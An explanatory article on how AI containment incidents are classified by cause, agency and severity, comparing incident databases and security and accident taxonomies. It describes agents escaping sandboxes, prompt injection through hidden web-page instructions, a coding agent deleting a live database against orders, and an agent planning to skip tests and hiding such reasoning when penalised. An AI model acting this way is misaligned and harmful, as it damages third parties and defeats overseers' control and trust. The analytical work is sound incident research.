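# Classifying AI containment incidents by cause, agency and severity

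## What an AI containment incident is and what there is to classify

An AI containment incident is an event in which an AI system acts beyond the limits that its developer, tester or user set for it. The subject drew wide attention in the summer of 2026. In August, LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) had all disclosed serious "containment failures" within a few weeks. Television coverage described agents "going rogue", as in Brangham (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*.

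Specialists described the events in different ways. The think tank IST, in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), wrote of models that broke through their boundaries and took actions no one had specifically authorised. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, looked at several cases from 2026 and found that in most of them the agent had used network access that someone had granted on purpose or left open by mistake through misconfiguration, and had not escaped a sandbox. Classifying an incident means working out whether the agent broke through a boundary or used access that was already open, and how bad the result was.

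### Agents and the limits around them

Most of these events involve an agent, which is an AI model that acts through tools in many steps, with little or no human direction between them. While a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent asked to repair a program opens the files, runs the code, reads the error messages and tries again. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list browsers, coding environments and bank accounts among the tools an agent may have.

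The harness, which Ezell and colleagues call scaffolding, is ordinary software that connects the model to its tools. It assembles the text that the model receives, passes the model's commands to the tools and brings back the results. A fault in the harness can therefore look like a fault in the model. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not receive all the error messages. The operator is the person or organisation that configures and runs the agent. This is often a business, a private user or an outside tester rather than the developer who trained the model.

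Containment is the set of technical and written limits, or boundaries, that should keep an agent's actions inside a defined space. Technical boundaries include sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where a model's actions should not affect outside systems, and network rules that can stop data from leaving them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* uses "containment" only for technical measures like these, which restrict what an agent is able to do. Such measures are useful because they do not depend on anyone's intentions. If a password never enters the sandbox, no user, model or attacker can extract it from there.

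Other boundaries are only instructions, such as telling an agent to leave a certain database alone. Training makes models more likely to obey, but measures aimed at the model affect only what an agent tends to do, as the same Anthropic article explains. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the system. The agent had been told repeatedly to make no changes, but it still had the access it needed to make them.

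The two types of boundary are harder to separate in practice. Many harnesses ask a human to approve each risky step, which is a technical barrier, but its strength depends on how closely the human pays attention. In Anthropic's usage data, users approved roughly 93% of such requests. An operator can also be wrong about which type of boundary is in place. For example, a tester who writes "you have no internet access" but forgets to cut the connection believes the boundary is enforced when it is only stated.

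### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that there was still no consensus definition of an AI incident in July 2025. But two definitions underlie much of the available data, and they differ in how they treat events in which nobody was harmed.

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of reported harms. Its current rules, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system "is implicated". To decide whether a system is implicated, editors ask whether the specific harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without it. The system need not be the only cause or even the main one, and the label implies neither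 a technical defect nor a breach of law. The harm is "alleged" because editors record what public sources claim and do not rule on whether the claims are right. A danger that has not yet produced an event is classed separately as an "issue".

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, starts from actual harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of them, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

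- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" any of these.

Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards. Atherton and McGregor count some of them as incidents, if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually is not, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the real example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which the database lists as Incident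 8. No one was hurt, so the OECD's wording would make it a hazard. Wei and Heim use "hazard" for a condition of the system before any event has taken place, and they count both near misses and harmful events as incidents.

These rules give some odd results for containment. Suppose an agent escapes its sandbox and tries to log in to a stranger's server, but the stranger's firewall blocks it. The database's editors could record an incident because an outside safeguard prevented the harm, while the OECD would call it a hazard. If the sandbox itself blocks the attempt, the editors would usually record no incident. A case where a watching tester stops the run is harder to classify, because the guide treats the worker at the power switch as external, yet its description of an AI system can include human operators.

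Neither definition mentions boundaries. An agent that leaves its sandbox and explores an outside network without doing damage has crossed a boundary, but neither collection may list it as an incident. Many AI incidents, such as voice-cloning fraud, don't involve containment at all. The number of AI incidents in a database is therefore a poor measure of how often containment fails.

### Cause, agency and severity

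A crossing of a containment boundary can be classified separately by cause, agency and severity, whatever threshold is used for counting it as an incident. Its cause is the set of conditions and acts without which it would not have happened. Agency is who or what chose the step that crossed the boundary, and what that party knew at the time. Severity is how much harm the crossing did or could have done.

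A hypothetical case shows why answering one question does not answer the others. A security firm runs an AI agent in a capture-the-flag exercise, a test in which the participant must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. The next morning, a parcel company that has no part in the exercise discovers that someone logged in to its server overnight from the security firm's network address and copied 200 customer records. Four different sequences of events could have led to this.

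| What happened | What made the crossing possible | Who chose the step | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Broken filter:** the agent found a flaw in the filter that confined it to the practice machines, and went through | A flaw in the barrier, and an agent able to exploit it | The agent, unasked | The filter's settings and the agent's commands |
| **Open network:** the tester meant to cut the internet connection and did not, and the agent came upon the parcel company's server while searching for its target | A misconfiguration | The agent, unasked, with no barrier to defeat | The network settings, and the agent's reasoning about what the server was |
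| **User's order:** an employee typed in the parcel company's address and told the agent to break in | Access that the employee had and passed on | The employee | The instructions to the agent |
| **Planted text:** the agent read a web page on which an outsider had hidden instructions to copy the records | Hostile text, and a harness that let it reach the model | The outsider, through the agent | The page as it stood that night |

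In every row, the parcel company loses the same 200 records and its log shows the same address. Real cases from 2026 match several of the rows.

Some common labels describe different columns of this table. "Open-path crossing" describes the cause, that the model had no technical barrier to defeat, while "model-initiated crossing" describes the agency, that the model took the step unasked. The open-network history fits both labels. Anthropic sorts the security risks of agents by origin: a user's misuse or carelessness, the model's own misbehaviour, or an external attacker. These categories adequately cover the employee's order, the broken filter and the planted text. The tester's forgotten setting does not clearly fit any of them, although the crossing would not have happened without it.

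Incidents in the same row can differ in what the agent or person responsible knew. In the open-network history, the agent might write in its reasoning that the parcel company's server is another practice target. Its act would then be a mistake, meaning a harmful act by a model that did not realise it was causing harm. If the agent instead writes that the customer names look real and that the exercise does not cover this machine, but copies the records anyway, the act is a case of misalignment, because the model knew it was going against its operator's intent. "Knew" can mean just that the transcript, the record of the agent's run, mentions the limit before the step that crosses it. The network setting is the same in both versions. Similarly, the employee could have acted from malice or mistyped an address.

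Severity is a separate question because it covers both the harm done and the harm risked. The harm done is equal in all four histories, but the harm risked may not be. Correcting one setting closes the open network, whereas an agent that found a way through one filter may find a way through the next. Harm can also be entirely potential. Kumar and colleagues set the Replit deletion beside researchers' June 2025 demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data without the user clicking on the malicious content. A paper on the flaw called it a "real-world exploit" in its title. The registry lists it as demonstrated only, because nobody had documented harm to a customer. This is recorded separately from who acted and how the event came to light.

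The four histories can also combine. Suppose the planted text succeeded only because the tester had left the network open, the harness passed web pages to the model unscreened, and a working password for the parcel company's server was in the agent's files. If any one of these conditions had been absent, the records would have stayed where they were, so each is a cause in the sense above. Kumar and colleagues call agent failures "system failures" because the model's behaviour does damage in combination with credentials, tools, untrusted content and delegated authority. Ezell and colleagues trace incidents along a chain of causes and point out that different people can repair different links. One person can improve the screening of inputs, and another can block the hostile site. If a form has room for only one cause, whoever fills it in must choose among several true answers, and a lawyer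 and an engineer may well choose differently.

### Who holds the evidence

The parcel company has a time, a network address, an account name and a list of files, but none of the items in the last column of the table. The security firm or the model's developer has the settings, the instructions and the transcript, and the web page may have changed since.

Ezell and colleagues write that an investigator needs three kinds of information: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools. Public incident databases depend on voluntary contributions and usually lack the sensitive parts of this information, especially the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the signals of an incident may be scattered among cloud providers,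 partner companies and the makers of downstream applications, so that no single actor sees them all.

The European Union and California require some developers to report serious events to the authorities, but neither requires anyone to publish the reports (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). Outsiders rely mostly on the news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system in which language models sort events in press coverage into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. The OECD does not independently verify the articles, and the monitor has no other source for facts the reporters did not know, such as whether the network was open.

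The operator's records would help a great deal, but they wouldn't settle every case. Anthropic's engineers warn that once planted text has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent wrote plainly in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat by skipping tests, but the same research found that penalising such reasoning in training can lead models to hide the behaviour. Finding no sign of intent in a transcript is therefore weaker evidence than finding a clear statement of it.

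The party with the best records of an incident often has the most to lose from what they show. Atherton and McGregor caution their editors that an institution's own documents can be authoritative about what it did but "self-protective about responsibility". In the invented case, the security firm would look better if it had been the victim of planted text than if it had forgotten a setting, and the parcel company cannot check which happened.

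## Cause categories in computer security and accident investigation

Security teams and accident investigators sorted events by cause long before AI agents existed, and people who describe containment incidents often borrow their categories. Nobody designed those categories for agents, so it is useful to test them on the four ways the invented parcel company's loss could have happened: a broken filter, an open network, an employee's order or planted text.

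### VERIS and the choice of an actor

VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, is a set of standard fields for describing security incidents. A VERIS record lists the actor behind the event, the action, the affected asset and the attribute of that asset that was compromised, such as its confidentiality. The American telecoms company Verizon uses VERIS to combine case data from almost a hundred contributors. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 31,000 incidents, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, in which data reached someone who had no right to it.

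External actors come from outside both the organisation and its business partners. They include criminal groups, lone hackers, former employees and governments, and the category also includes nature and random chance. Internal actors are employees, contractors and others the organisation trusts with access. Partners are suppliers, hosting companies and outsourced IT support. A coder can list several actors, and VERIS also has an "unknown" option. In the 2026 data, external actors account for 88% of breaches and internal actors for 12%.

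The right class depends on who is recording the incident. For the parcel company, the agent is external whatever happened that night. For the security firm, it looks internal, because it ran on the firm's own machines with access the firm had granted. If the firm rents the agent from a supplier, a coder could argue for the partner class, although Verizon reserves that class for partners that initiate an incident and excludes those an attacker only used as a route. None of the three definitions mentions AI agents, so a coder must first decide whether software can be an actor.

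The seven action classes raise similar problems.

| Action class | What it covers | An agent that acts unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Intentional access without authorisation, or beyond it, by defeating a technical safeguard | Fits the broken filter if the coder accepts that an agent can act intentionally; fits the open network less well |
| Malware | Malicious code that changes how a device works without the owner's informed consent | The agent is code, but the operator installed it on purpose and nobody wrote it to do harm |
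| Social | Deceiving or pressuring the people who use a system | Fits only if the agent deceives a person; planted text deceives the agent, which is not one |
| Misuse | Using entrusted access for a purpose, or in a manner, that nobody intended | Close to the Replit deletion, if an organisation can "entrust" access to software |
| Error | Something that someone did wrongly or failed to do, without meaning to | Fits the tester who forgot to cut the connection, but leaves out what the agent did next |
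| Physical | Threats that involve proximity, possession or force | Rarely relevant |
| Environmental | Natural events and hazards in the surroundings, such as floods | Not relevant |

The line between malware and hacking is especially awkward to apply to AI agents. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which maps VERIS to a catalogue of attack techniques, summarizes malware as automated activity and hacking as "hands-on-keyboard activity". An agent is automated, but it issues commands one at a time and reads each result before choosing the next, much as a person at a keyboard would.

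According to VERIS's *Threat Actions*, most incidents involve several actions, so a coder could record both the tester's error and the agent's intrusion for the open-network history. The actor field is harder to fill in because the same facts lead to different entries depending on whether the agent counts as an actor. Under a rule in VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014), an insider who accidentally leaves an application open to attack is not a threat actor if someone else then breaches it. The tester is therefore left out of the actor field if the agent counts as someone else, but is the only actor listed if the agent counts only as software.

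So far, AI appears in this literature mainly as a tool that people use. Verizon and Anthropic studied 793 threat actors who had misused Anthropic's models between March 2025 and February 2026, and found that the median actor had sought help with about 15 attack techniques. In some of the more novel cases the agent made "executive decisions about the targets", but the actor in the analysis is still the person or group using the model. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) also covers employees who send company data to unapproved AI services, a non-malicious insider action. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that the October 2026 release of ATT&CK, the non-profit's catalogue of attackers' techniques, added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques. A technique is something an actor uses, so these additions do not settle how to classify an agent that nobody directed.

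Verizon's incident data for the 2026 report end on 31 October 2025, before the containment failures that developers disclosed in the summer of 2026, so the next edition will be the first that could include them.

### The EU's root-cause classes

The European Union's scheme leaves the actor aside and classifies what triggered the incident. NIS Cooperation Group's *Cybersecurity Incident Taxonomy* (2018) is the work of a body made up of the member states, the European Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Its purpose is to give officials a common language during large incidents, and it has five root-cause classes, which it treats as mutually exclusive:

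- system failure: something in the system broke without an external cause, such as hardware, a piece of software or a procedure
- natural phenomenon: for example a storm, a flood or a solar flare
- human error: the system worked correctly but someone used it wrongly
- malicious action: a cyberattack, sabotage, theft or an attack by an insider
- third-party failure: an outside service, such as the power supply, went down

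The planted text is a malicious action, and so is the employee's order, unless the employee mistyped an address, which would make it human error. The other two histories are harder to classify. A coder could file the broken filter under system failure, since a software flaw let the agent through. But the flaw did no harm until the agent found and used it, and the class doesn't cover that step. The open network is a human error by the tester. That label fits well enough if the agent mistook the parcel company's server for a practice machine. But if the agent wrote in its reasoning that the customer names looked real and copied them anyway, "the system worked correctly" is a poor description of the incident.

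The boundaries between the classes are unclear even when no AI is involved. One of the taxonomy's worked examples is a software update that disables a power plant's control systems. The NIS Cooperation Group classifies it as a system failure and labels it "maintenance error", although a person presumably made the error. The group also expects classifications to change as facts emerge, because an apparent cyberattack may turn out to be a human error. Incidents involving AI agents seem especially likely to be reclassified in this way. The parcel company sees an attack on the first morning, but the security firm may not find its own open connection until days later.

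An update for NIS2, the EU's revised cybersecurity directive, kept the five classes and added none for AI agents. But reporting has become more flexible. ENISA's *Incident Reporting with CIRAS V2 Manual*, the guide to its reporting platform, allows several root causes for one incident, so an authority could record both a system failure and a human error. The member states agreed on common reporting templates in May 2026, and the European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026) announced a plan to make them mandatory. Another reporting format, described in the unofficial online guide *Cause Types*, lets the reporter give several causes, state how confident they are, and mark whether a cause arose inside the organisation, at a contractor or elsewhere in the supply chain. For an agent incident, the reporter could list the tester's setting separately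 from a tendency that the developer's training left in the model.

Tallies of root causes also depend on who reports. In the EU's figures, system failures far outnumbered malicious actions for years, but malicious actions moved ahead in 2025. Otmar Lendl, writing for CERT.at, Austria's national computer emergency team, complained in *Incident Reporting* (2026) that the published figures included no explanation for the change. In the Austrian data, voluntary reports contain a much higher share of malicious activity than mandatory ones, so a change in reporting could explain some or all of the shift. A tally of agent incidents would have the same weakness, because victims will tend to report attacks and operators will tend to report faults.

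A cause list written specifically for AI can still omit the model's own choices. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes four causes of failure: AI misconfiguration, predictive maintenance error, security vulnerability and human-related AI error. These cover the tester's open connection and the flaw in the filter, but there is no entry for a model that chose the step itself.

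### Reason's errors, violations and latent conditions

Accident investigators have paid more attention to people who do harm without meaning to, so their categories fit many agent incidents better. The British psychologist James Reason set out the most influential categories in *Human Error* (1990). He asked whether the person had a plan, whether the actions followed it, and whether the plan achieved its aim.

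In a slip or a lapse, the plan is sound but the execution fails. A slip is a failure of attention, such as pressing the wrong one of two neighbouring switches, and a lapse is a failure of memory, such as leaving out a step. In a planning mistake, the person carries out the plan as intended, but the plan is wrong for the situation. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. Reason distinguished violations from sabotage because most people who break safety rules want to save time or get the job done, not to cause damage.

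Counterparts for agents are easy to find. An agent that plans to empty a temporary folder but enters the path of a live one has made something like a slip. If a run goes on so long that the harness drops an early instruction from the text it sends to the model, the result looks like a lapse. An agent that takes the parcel company's server for a practice target has made a planning mistake, though it may carry out the plan flawlessly. All three are mistakes in the broader sense used for agents. If the agent notes that the server is off limits and logs in anyway, the nearest match is a violation.

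The violation category is useful because the security schemes have trouble with deliberate acts committed without malice. Verizon observes that many breaches by insiders come from mistakes, misconfigurations and "creative shortcuts and unapproved workarounds". An agent that gets round a filter to finish its exercise is more like an employee using an unapproved workaround than a malicious intruder. Still, Reason's categories depend on what the person intended and knew. An investigator can interview a pilot about that, but usually has to rely on the transcript for an agent.

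Reason also distinguished active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects show almost at once. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and maintenance staff create earlier, and they can go unnoticed for years until they combine with an active failure. In his Swiss cheese model, each layer of defence is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

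In the open-network history, the login is the active failure. The forgotten setting was already there, perhaps because the firm never required anyone to check the connection before a test. Investigators who stop at the active failure usually blame the pilot or the nurse. With an agent, they would blame "the AI", and the firm could run the next test with the check still missing.

### HFACS and how far its users agree

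Reason described kinds of failure but did not provide a form for coding hundreds of accident reports. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann built one for aviation around 2000, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). Ezell and colleagues, who propose their own framework for agents, describe its four levels. Unsafe acts, such as skill-based errors, are closest to the accident. The next level is preconditions, such as the physical environment, followed by unsafe supervision, such as planning an inappropriate operation, and then organisational influences. The common version divides the four levels into 19 categories.

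Much of this carries over to the security firm. A manager's decision to schedule a test with intrusion tools on a machine that nobody had checked would count as unsafe supervision, and a firm's failure to allow time for checks would be an organisational influence. These two upper levels concern people, so they need no change. Some lower-level categories, such as fatigue, illness and poor teamwork in the cockpit, fit humans better than agents. An agent's preconditions would have to be things like missing error messages, or a real server that looks just like a practice one.

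A coding scheme is only useful for comparison if different people give the same event the same code. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two coders agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction makes a large difference for rare categories. If two coders each apply a category to a random 5% of accidents, they will agree on about 90.5% of cases, nearly always because neither applied it. Actual agreement of 92% would then give a kappa of only about 0.16.

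Agreement between raters using HFACS varies across studies. Wiegmann and Shappell (2001) reported a kappa of 0.71 for 119 commercial aviation accidents in the United States, which most researchers would call good. Wen-Chin Li and Don Harris (2006) studied 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force and found kappas from 0.44 to 0.83 across categories. Raw agreement in the same study looked much better, at 72% to 96%. Nikki Olsen and Steven Shorrock (2010) tested an Australian military adaptation at an air traffic control unit and found low agreement even on the broad categories.

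Tara Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015) reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most had reported acceptable reliability. Two of the three reviewers had created the system, so they had a stake in that conclusion. They also found that coders agreed more when they had more training and when users made fewer changes to the original categories, which is informative despite the reviewers' stake. An adaptation for AI agents would need many changes, and at first it would have few experienced coders.

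The better figures also come from a fairly easy version of the task. In the 2001 study, the coders sorted causes that official crash investigators had already identified. No independent investigator has identified the causes of most agent incidents, so two coders may disagree about what happened before they choose a category. HFACS figures therefore probably overstate how well people would agree on agent incidents.

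### Leveson's systems approach

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects to treating accidents as chains of failures, as these schemes do. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that accidents in complex systems often happen when every component works as specified. These accidents result from how the components interact and from controls that fail to keep the whole system within safe limits. She also thinks naming a root cause does harm, because investigators tend to stop at the first cause that is easy to blame or fix.

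Her method starts by mapping the control structure. Each controller, whether a regulator, a manager or a machine, issues commands to something below it and receives feedback about the results. It also has a process model, its picture of the current state of what it controls. Investigators work out what each controller was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable given its process model and the feedback it had.

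In the open-network case, the tester's process model was wrong because the tester believed the connection was off. The investigator then asks why nothing corrected this belief. Perhaps the test software didn't display network status, or the manager's checklist covered the practice machines but not the connection. The agent can also be a controller. If its instructions described a closed exercise, it had some reason to treat every machine it could reach as a target, and the harness gave it no sign otherwise.

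Leveson's framework suits agent incidents because it has always included automated controllers. An analyst can describe the agent's part without first deciding whether software can have intentions. The analyst can still distinguish an agent that had a false model of the network from one that had an accurate model and went ahead, because a false process model and a bad decision rule are different faults that need different repairs.

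The drawback is that the method produces an explanation, often a long one, rather than a code that can be counted. A database editor with 500 news reports could not use it, because most of them would not include the tester's checklist or the feedback the agent received. It suits an investigator with access to the firm's staff and records.

### Tool or insider

Many of these difficulties stem from a disagreement about what an agent resembles. On one view, an agent is a tool and cannot commit acts, so every boundary crossing must result from operator error, a software fault or deliberate misuse. The older schemes tend toward this view by default, as does Agarwal and Nene's list. The events of 2026 also lend it some support, because in most of the Coalition for Secure AI's cases the path the agent took was already open.

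The tool view keeps attention on the people who can prevent the next incident. A firm that forgot to disconnect its test machine cannot shift responsibility to a model. But the view discards information about how the agent behaved. Suppose two agents find the same open connection, and one stops to report it while the other copies the records. The tester made the same error in both cases, so a scheme that records only the error would omit the difference between the agents, which is what a buyer or regulator would most like to know. "Software fault" is not much better as a label for the broken filter. It implies a defect that a programmer can locate and patch, but operators often want an agent that can find a way past obstacles.

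The rival view compares an agent to an insider. Rework, a software vendor, writes that security researchers increasingly regard agents as an "unmanaged insider", with an employee's access but none of the accountability. As a vendor, Rework has an interest in such warnings, and its point is mainly about access. The argument from behaviour is stronger. *Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, makes the comparison in its subtitle, "How LLMs could be insider threats". An agent that receives legitimate access, meets an obstacle and plans a way round it is doing what the misuse class describes. The comparison also suggests sensible precautions that firms already know from managing staff, such as granting the least access needed for a job and keeping logs that the insider cannot edit.

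AI agents differ from human insiders in psychology and scale. When security teams suspect an employee, they look for money troubles, grudges or contacts with a competitor, none of which has an obvious equivalent in a model. An employee also knows whether they are at work or in a training exercise, while an agent may have no reliable way to tell. Finally, an insider is one person at one firm, but the same model may be running at thousands of firms. A tendency that shows up in one incident therefore concerns the developer and every other customer, and it remains everywhere else if one firm stops using the model.

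The insider view seems more useful for describing how an agent behaved, and the tool view for deciding who should fix what. VERIS could accommodate both, because a record can hold several actors and actions. The tester would appear under error and the agent under misuse. VERIS would need to add a new kind of actor and change its 2014 rule on contributory errors, because listing the agent as an actor would otherwise remove the tester.

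## How AI incident databases record cause and intent

Public AI incident databases draw on news coverage, which for a containment incident is often based on a single statement by the developer. Four general databases are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AIAAIC repository and the MIT AI Incident Tracker.

### From a news report to a record

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review it. The guide by Atherton and McGregor distinguishes a report, which is a source document such as an article or a company statement, from an incident ID, which is the editors' own short account of one event. An editor works roughly as follows:

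1. Check that the source describes a specific event that meets the database's definition of an incident.
2. Search for an existing record of the same event. If there is one, attach the new source to it. A later lawsuit or a regulator's letter does not create a new incident.
3. Store the source's text, author and date without rewriting them.
4. For a new incident, write a title, choose a date and describe the event in about 500 characters.
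5. Enter the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved.
6. Run a "60-second check" for problems such as an overconfident title.

None of these fields covers cause or intent. The guide suggests looking at an event as misuse by a person, a failure of the system or a security problem, but it calls these categories "analytical aids" and does not require editors to choose one. It also advises editors to leave their own interpretation of intent out of the description. This suits an archive of allegations, but the cause of a crossing therefore appears only in the description, if the editor included it.

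Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new incident IDs between May and July 2026, with the highest reaching 1618. Slides from the AI Incident Database list 6,173 reports in total. Atherton told TIME that journalists cover only some real incidents and that not all of their coverage reaches the database.

The OECD's monitor is automated. According to the OECD, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents or hazards. The models then label each article separately, based on its text, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are labelled hazards. Another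 model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and other details using three articles from highly ranked outlets. It also checks whether the event matches any of the ten most similar ones already in the monitor.

Because the vote counts articles, a wave of opinion pieces about a containment incident could outvote a few factual reports. The monitor also adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to end up as a separate event. This is a problem when a developer publishes its findings weeks after the first news. In mid-November 2026, the OECD listed about 19,051 entries, roughly twelve times as many as the AI Incident Database, but its total includes hazards as well as incidents, and some duplicates.

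The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository also takes submissions from the public. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its definition of an incident covers sudden crises, losses and disruptions that the public learns about, whether they did harm or only could have. An escape that harmed nobody could therefore qualify, provided it became public.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its reports from records in the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to code them. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker covers 1,600 incidents and that Arcola AI operates the software. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described an early version that called Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model twice for each incident. The first call summarised the reports and assigned codes for cause. The second rated severity from only a list of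 harms, because commentary in the original articles had led to wrong ratings. The software stored a short justification for every code so that readers could check the model's reasoning.

That version did not give the cause codes the same protection from commentary. A headline about a rogue model could plausibly make "AI" more likely to be coded as the responsible party, though nobody seems to have tested this.

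### Entity, intent and timing

The tracker's cause codes come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks that researchers compiled from many earlier documents. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines three fields and shows how a language model had filled them in for 988 incidents by July 2026.

| Field | What the coder decides | Incidents per value |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decisions or actions appear as the main cause | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
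| Intent | Whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | Whether it arose before or after the system went into use | Post-deployment 958, pre-deployment 22, other 8 |

In its more recent figures, MIT tags about half of all incidents as intentional and only 2% as pre-deployment. Much of the intentional half is presumably fraud and deepfakes, since malicious use is the largest risk category in the data.

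The definition of the intent field does not state whose goal counts, which matters a great deal for agents. One example of an intentional risk is an AI that someone programmed to deceive, where the intent is a human's. But a coder who has entered "AI" as the entity may well read "intentional" as describing the AI's intent. A reader of the data therefore cannot tell whether an incident coded "AI" and "intentional" is one where a developer built a harmful system or one where a model chose a harmful step.

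The difficulty arises partly because the repository's fields were designed for statements about possible future risks. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether such taxonomies can be adapted to past events.

### Intent and autonomy in the CSET fields

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had two human annotators classify each incident independently, and a peer review followed. Of the 100 incidents covered on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, the annotators classed 72 as accidents, 4 as "deliberate or expected" and 24 as unclear.

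CSET classifies an event as deliberate or expected if the system probably acted more or less as at least one of the people or organisations responsible for it expected. It classifies an event as an accident if the harm arose because the system acted in an unexpected way. These definitions avoid any question about a model's state of mind, but they can give strange results. At the parcel company, the employee's order would count as deliberate, while the broken filter, the open network and the planted text would probably all be accidents, because nobody responsible for the agent expected what it did. The planted text would be an accident even though an outsider wrote it to steal the records.

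The autonomy field does not distinguish the four histories either. "High" autonomy means that no human takes part in carrying out the system's actions, "medium" that a human oversees them, and "low" that the system only advises a human, who then acts. An agent running overnight is rated "high" in all four. The field records how the operator set the system up, but not who chose the step that crossed the boundary.

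CSET also sorted causes within the AI system into three types. In a specification failure, the system's behaviour does not match what the designer or operator really wanted. In a robustness failure, the system becomes unsafe because of its environment or inputs. In an assurance failure, nobody can adequately monitor or control the system. The counts add up to more than 100, so annotators could evidently choose more than one type. They might reasonably have chosen all three for the open network, but would still have had nowhere to record the setting the tester forgot.

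### Known and potential technical causes

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) covers the technical reasons for a failure and records how sure the annotator is of each. Outsiders seldom know the exact cause, as Pittaras and McGregor note in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, so the annotator first records the system's purpose, which is nearly always in the news report. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose, uses them and expert knowledge to infer how the system probably worked, and finally infers what probably went wrong.

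One example is a Facebook translation error. A Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic, Facebook translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The system's goal was clearly translation. Reports mentioned that Facebook had moved to neural networks, and experts know that such systems do badly in languages and dialects with little training data. An annotator can therefore propose limited training data and a skewed sample as causes, although no report established either.

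Annotators mark a label "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if they think it is more likely than not. They also attach the supporting passage and explain their reasoning. The annotators were trained machine-learning researchers, and the form let them list several causes for each incident. In the first 41 incidents, they listed an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident. They marked only 48.68% of labels as known and the other 51.32% as potential.

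The method makes its uncertainty explicit, but it is less well suited to new kinds of event because it draws likely explanations from similar past cases. In the summer of 2026, there were few past cases of an agent leaving a test environment. GMF also covers only technical causes, such as a flaw in a network filter, so it excludes causes such as a misunderstanding between a developer and its testing contractor.

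### Uncertainty that better reporting cannot remove

Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents in the AI Incident Database, together with the CSET and GMF codings, and described four recurring problems for editors. Some incidents have no clear beginning or end, and some recur in much the same form because one system serves many people. Some harms are spread so thinly across society that it is hard to identify a single victim. The fourth problem is uncertainty about the facts, which most directly affects how editors record cause.

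A database editor may lack a fact about an incident because it has not been published or because nobody can obtain it. A company may hold logs that it does not publish, and a reporting law could change that. Such a law does not help if the logs are incomplete, corrupted or destroyed. Causation is even harder to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the AI system had behaved differently.

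This last point seems a little too pessimistic for software agents. Unlike a database editor, a developer that still has the model and the test environment can rerun the exercise with the network closed, or with a different instruction, and see how often the model takes the same step. That would not prove what would have happened in the original incident, but it would give much better evidence than anyone could get for a car crash.

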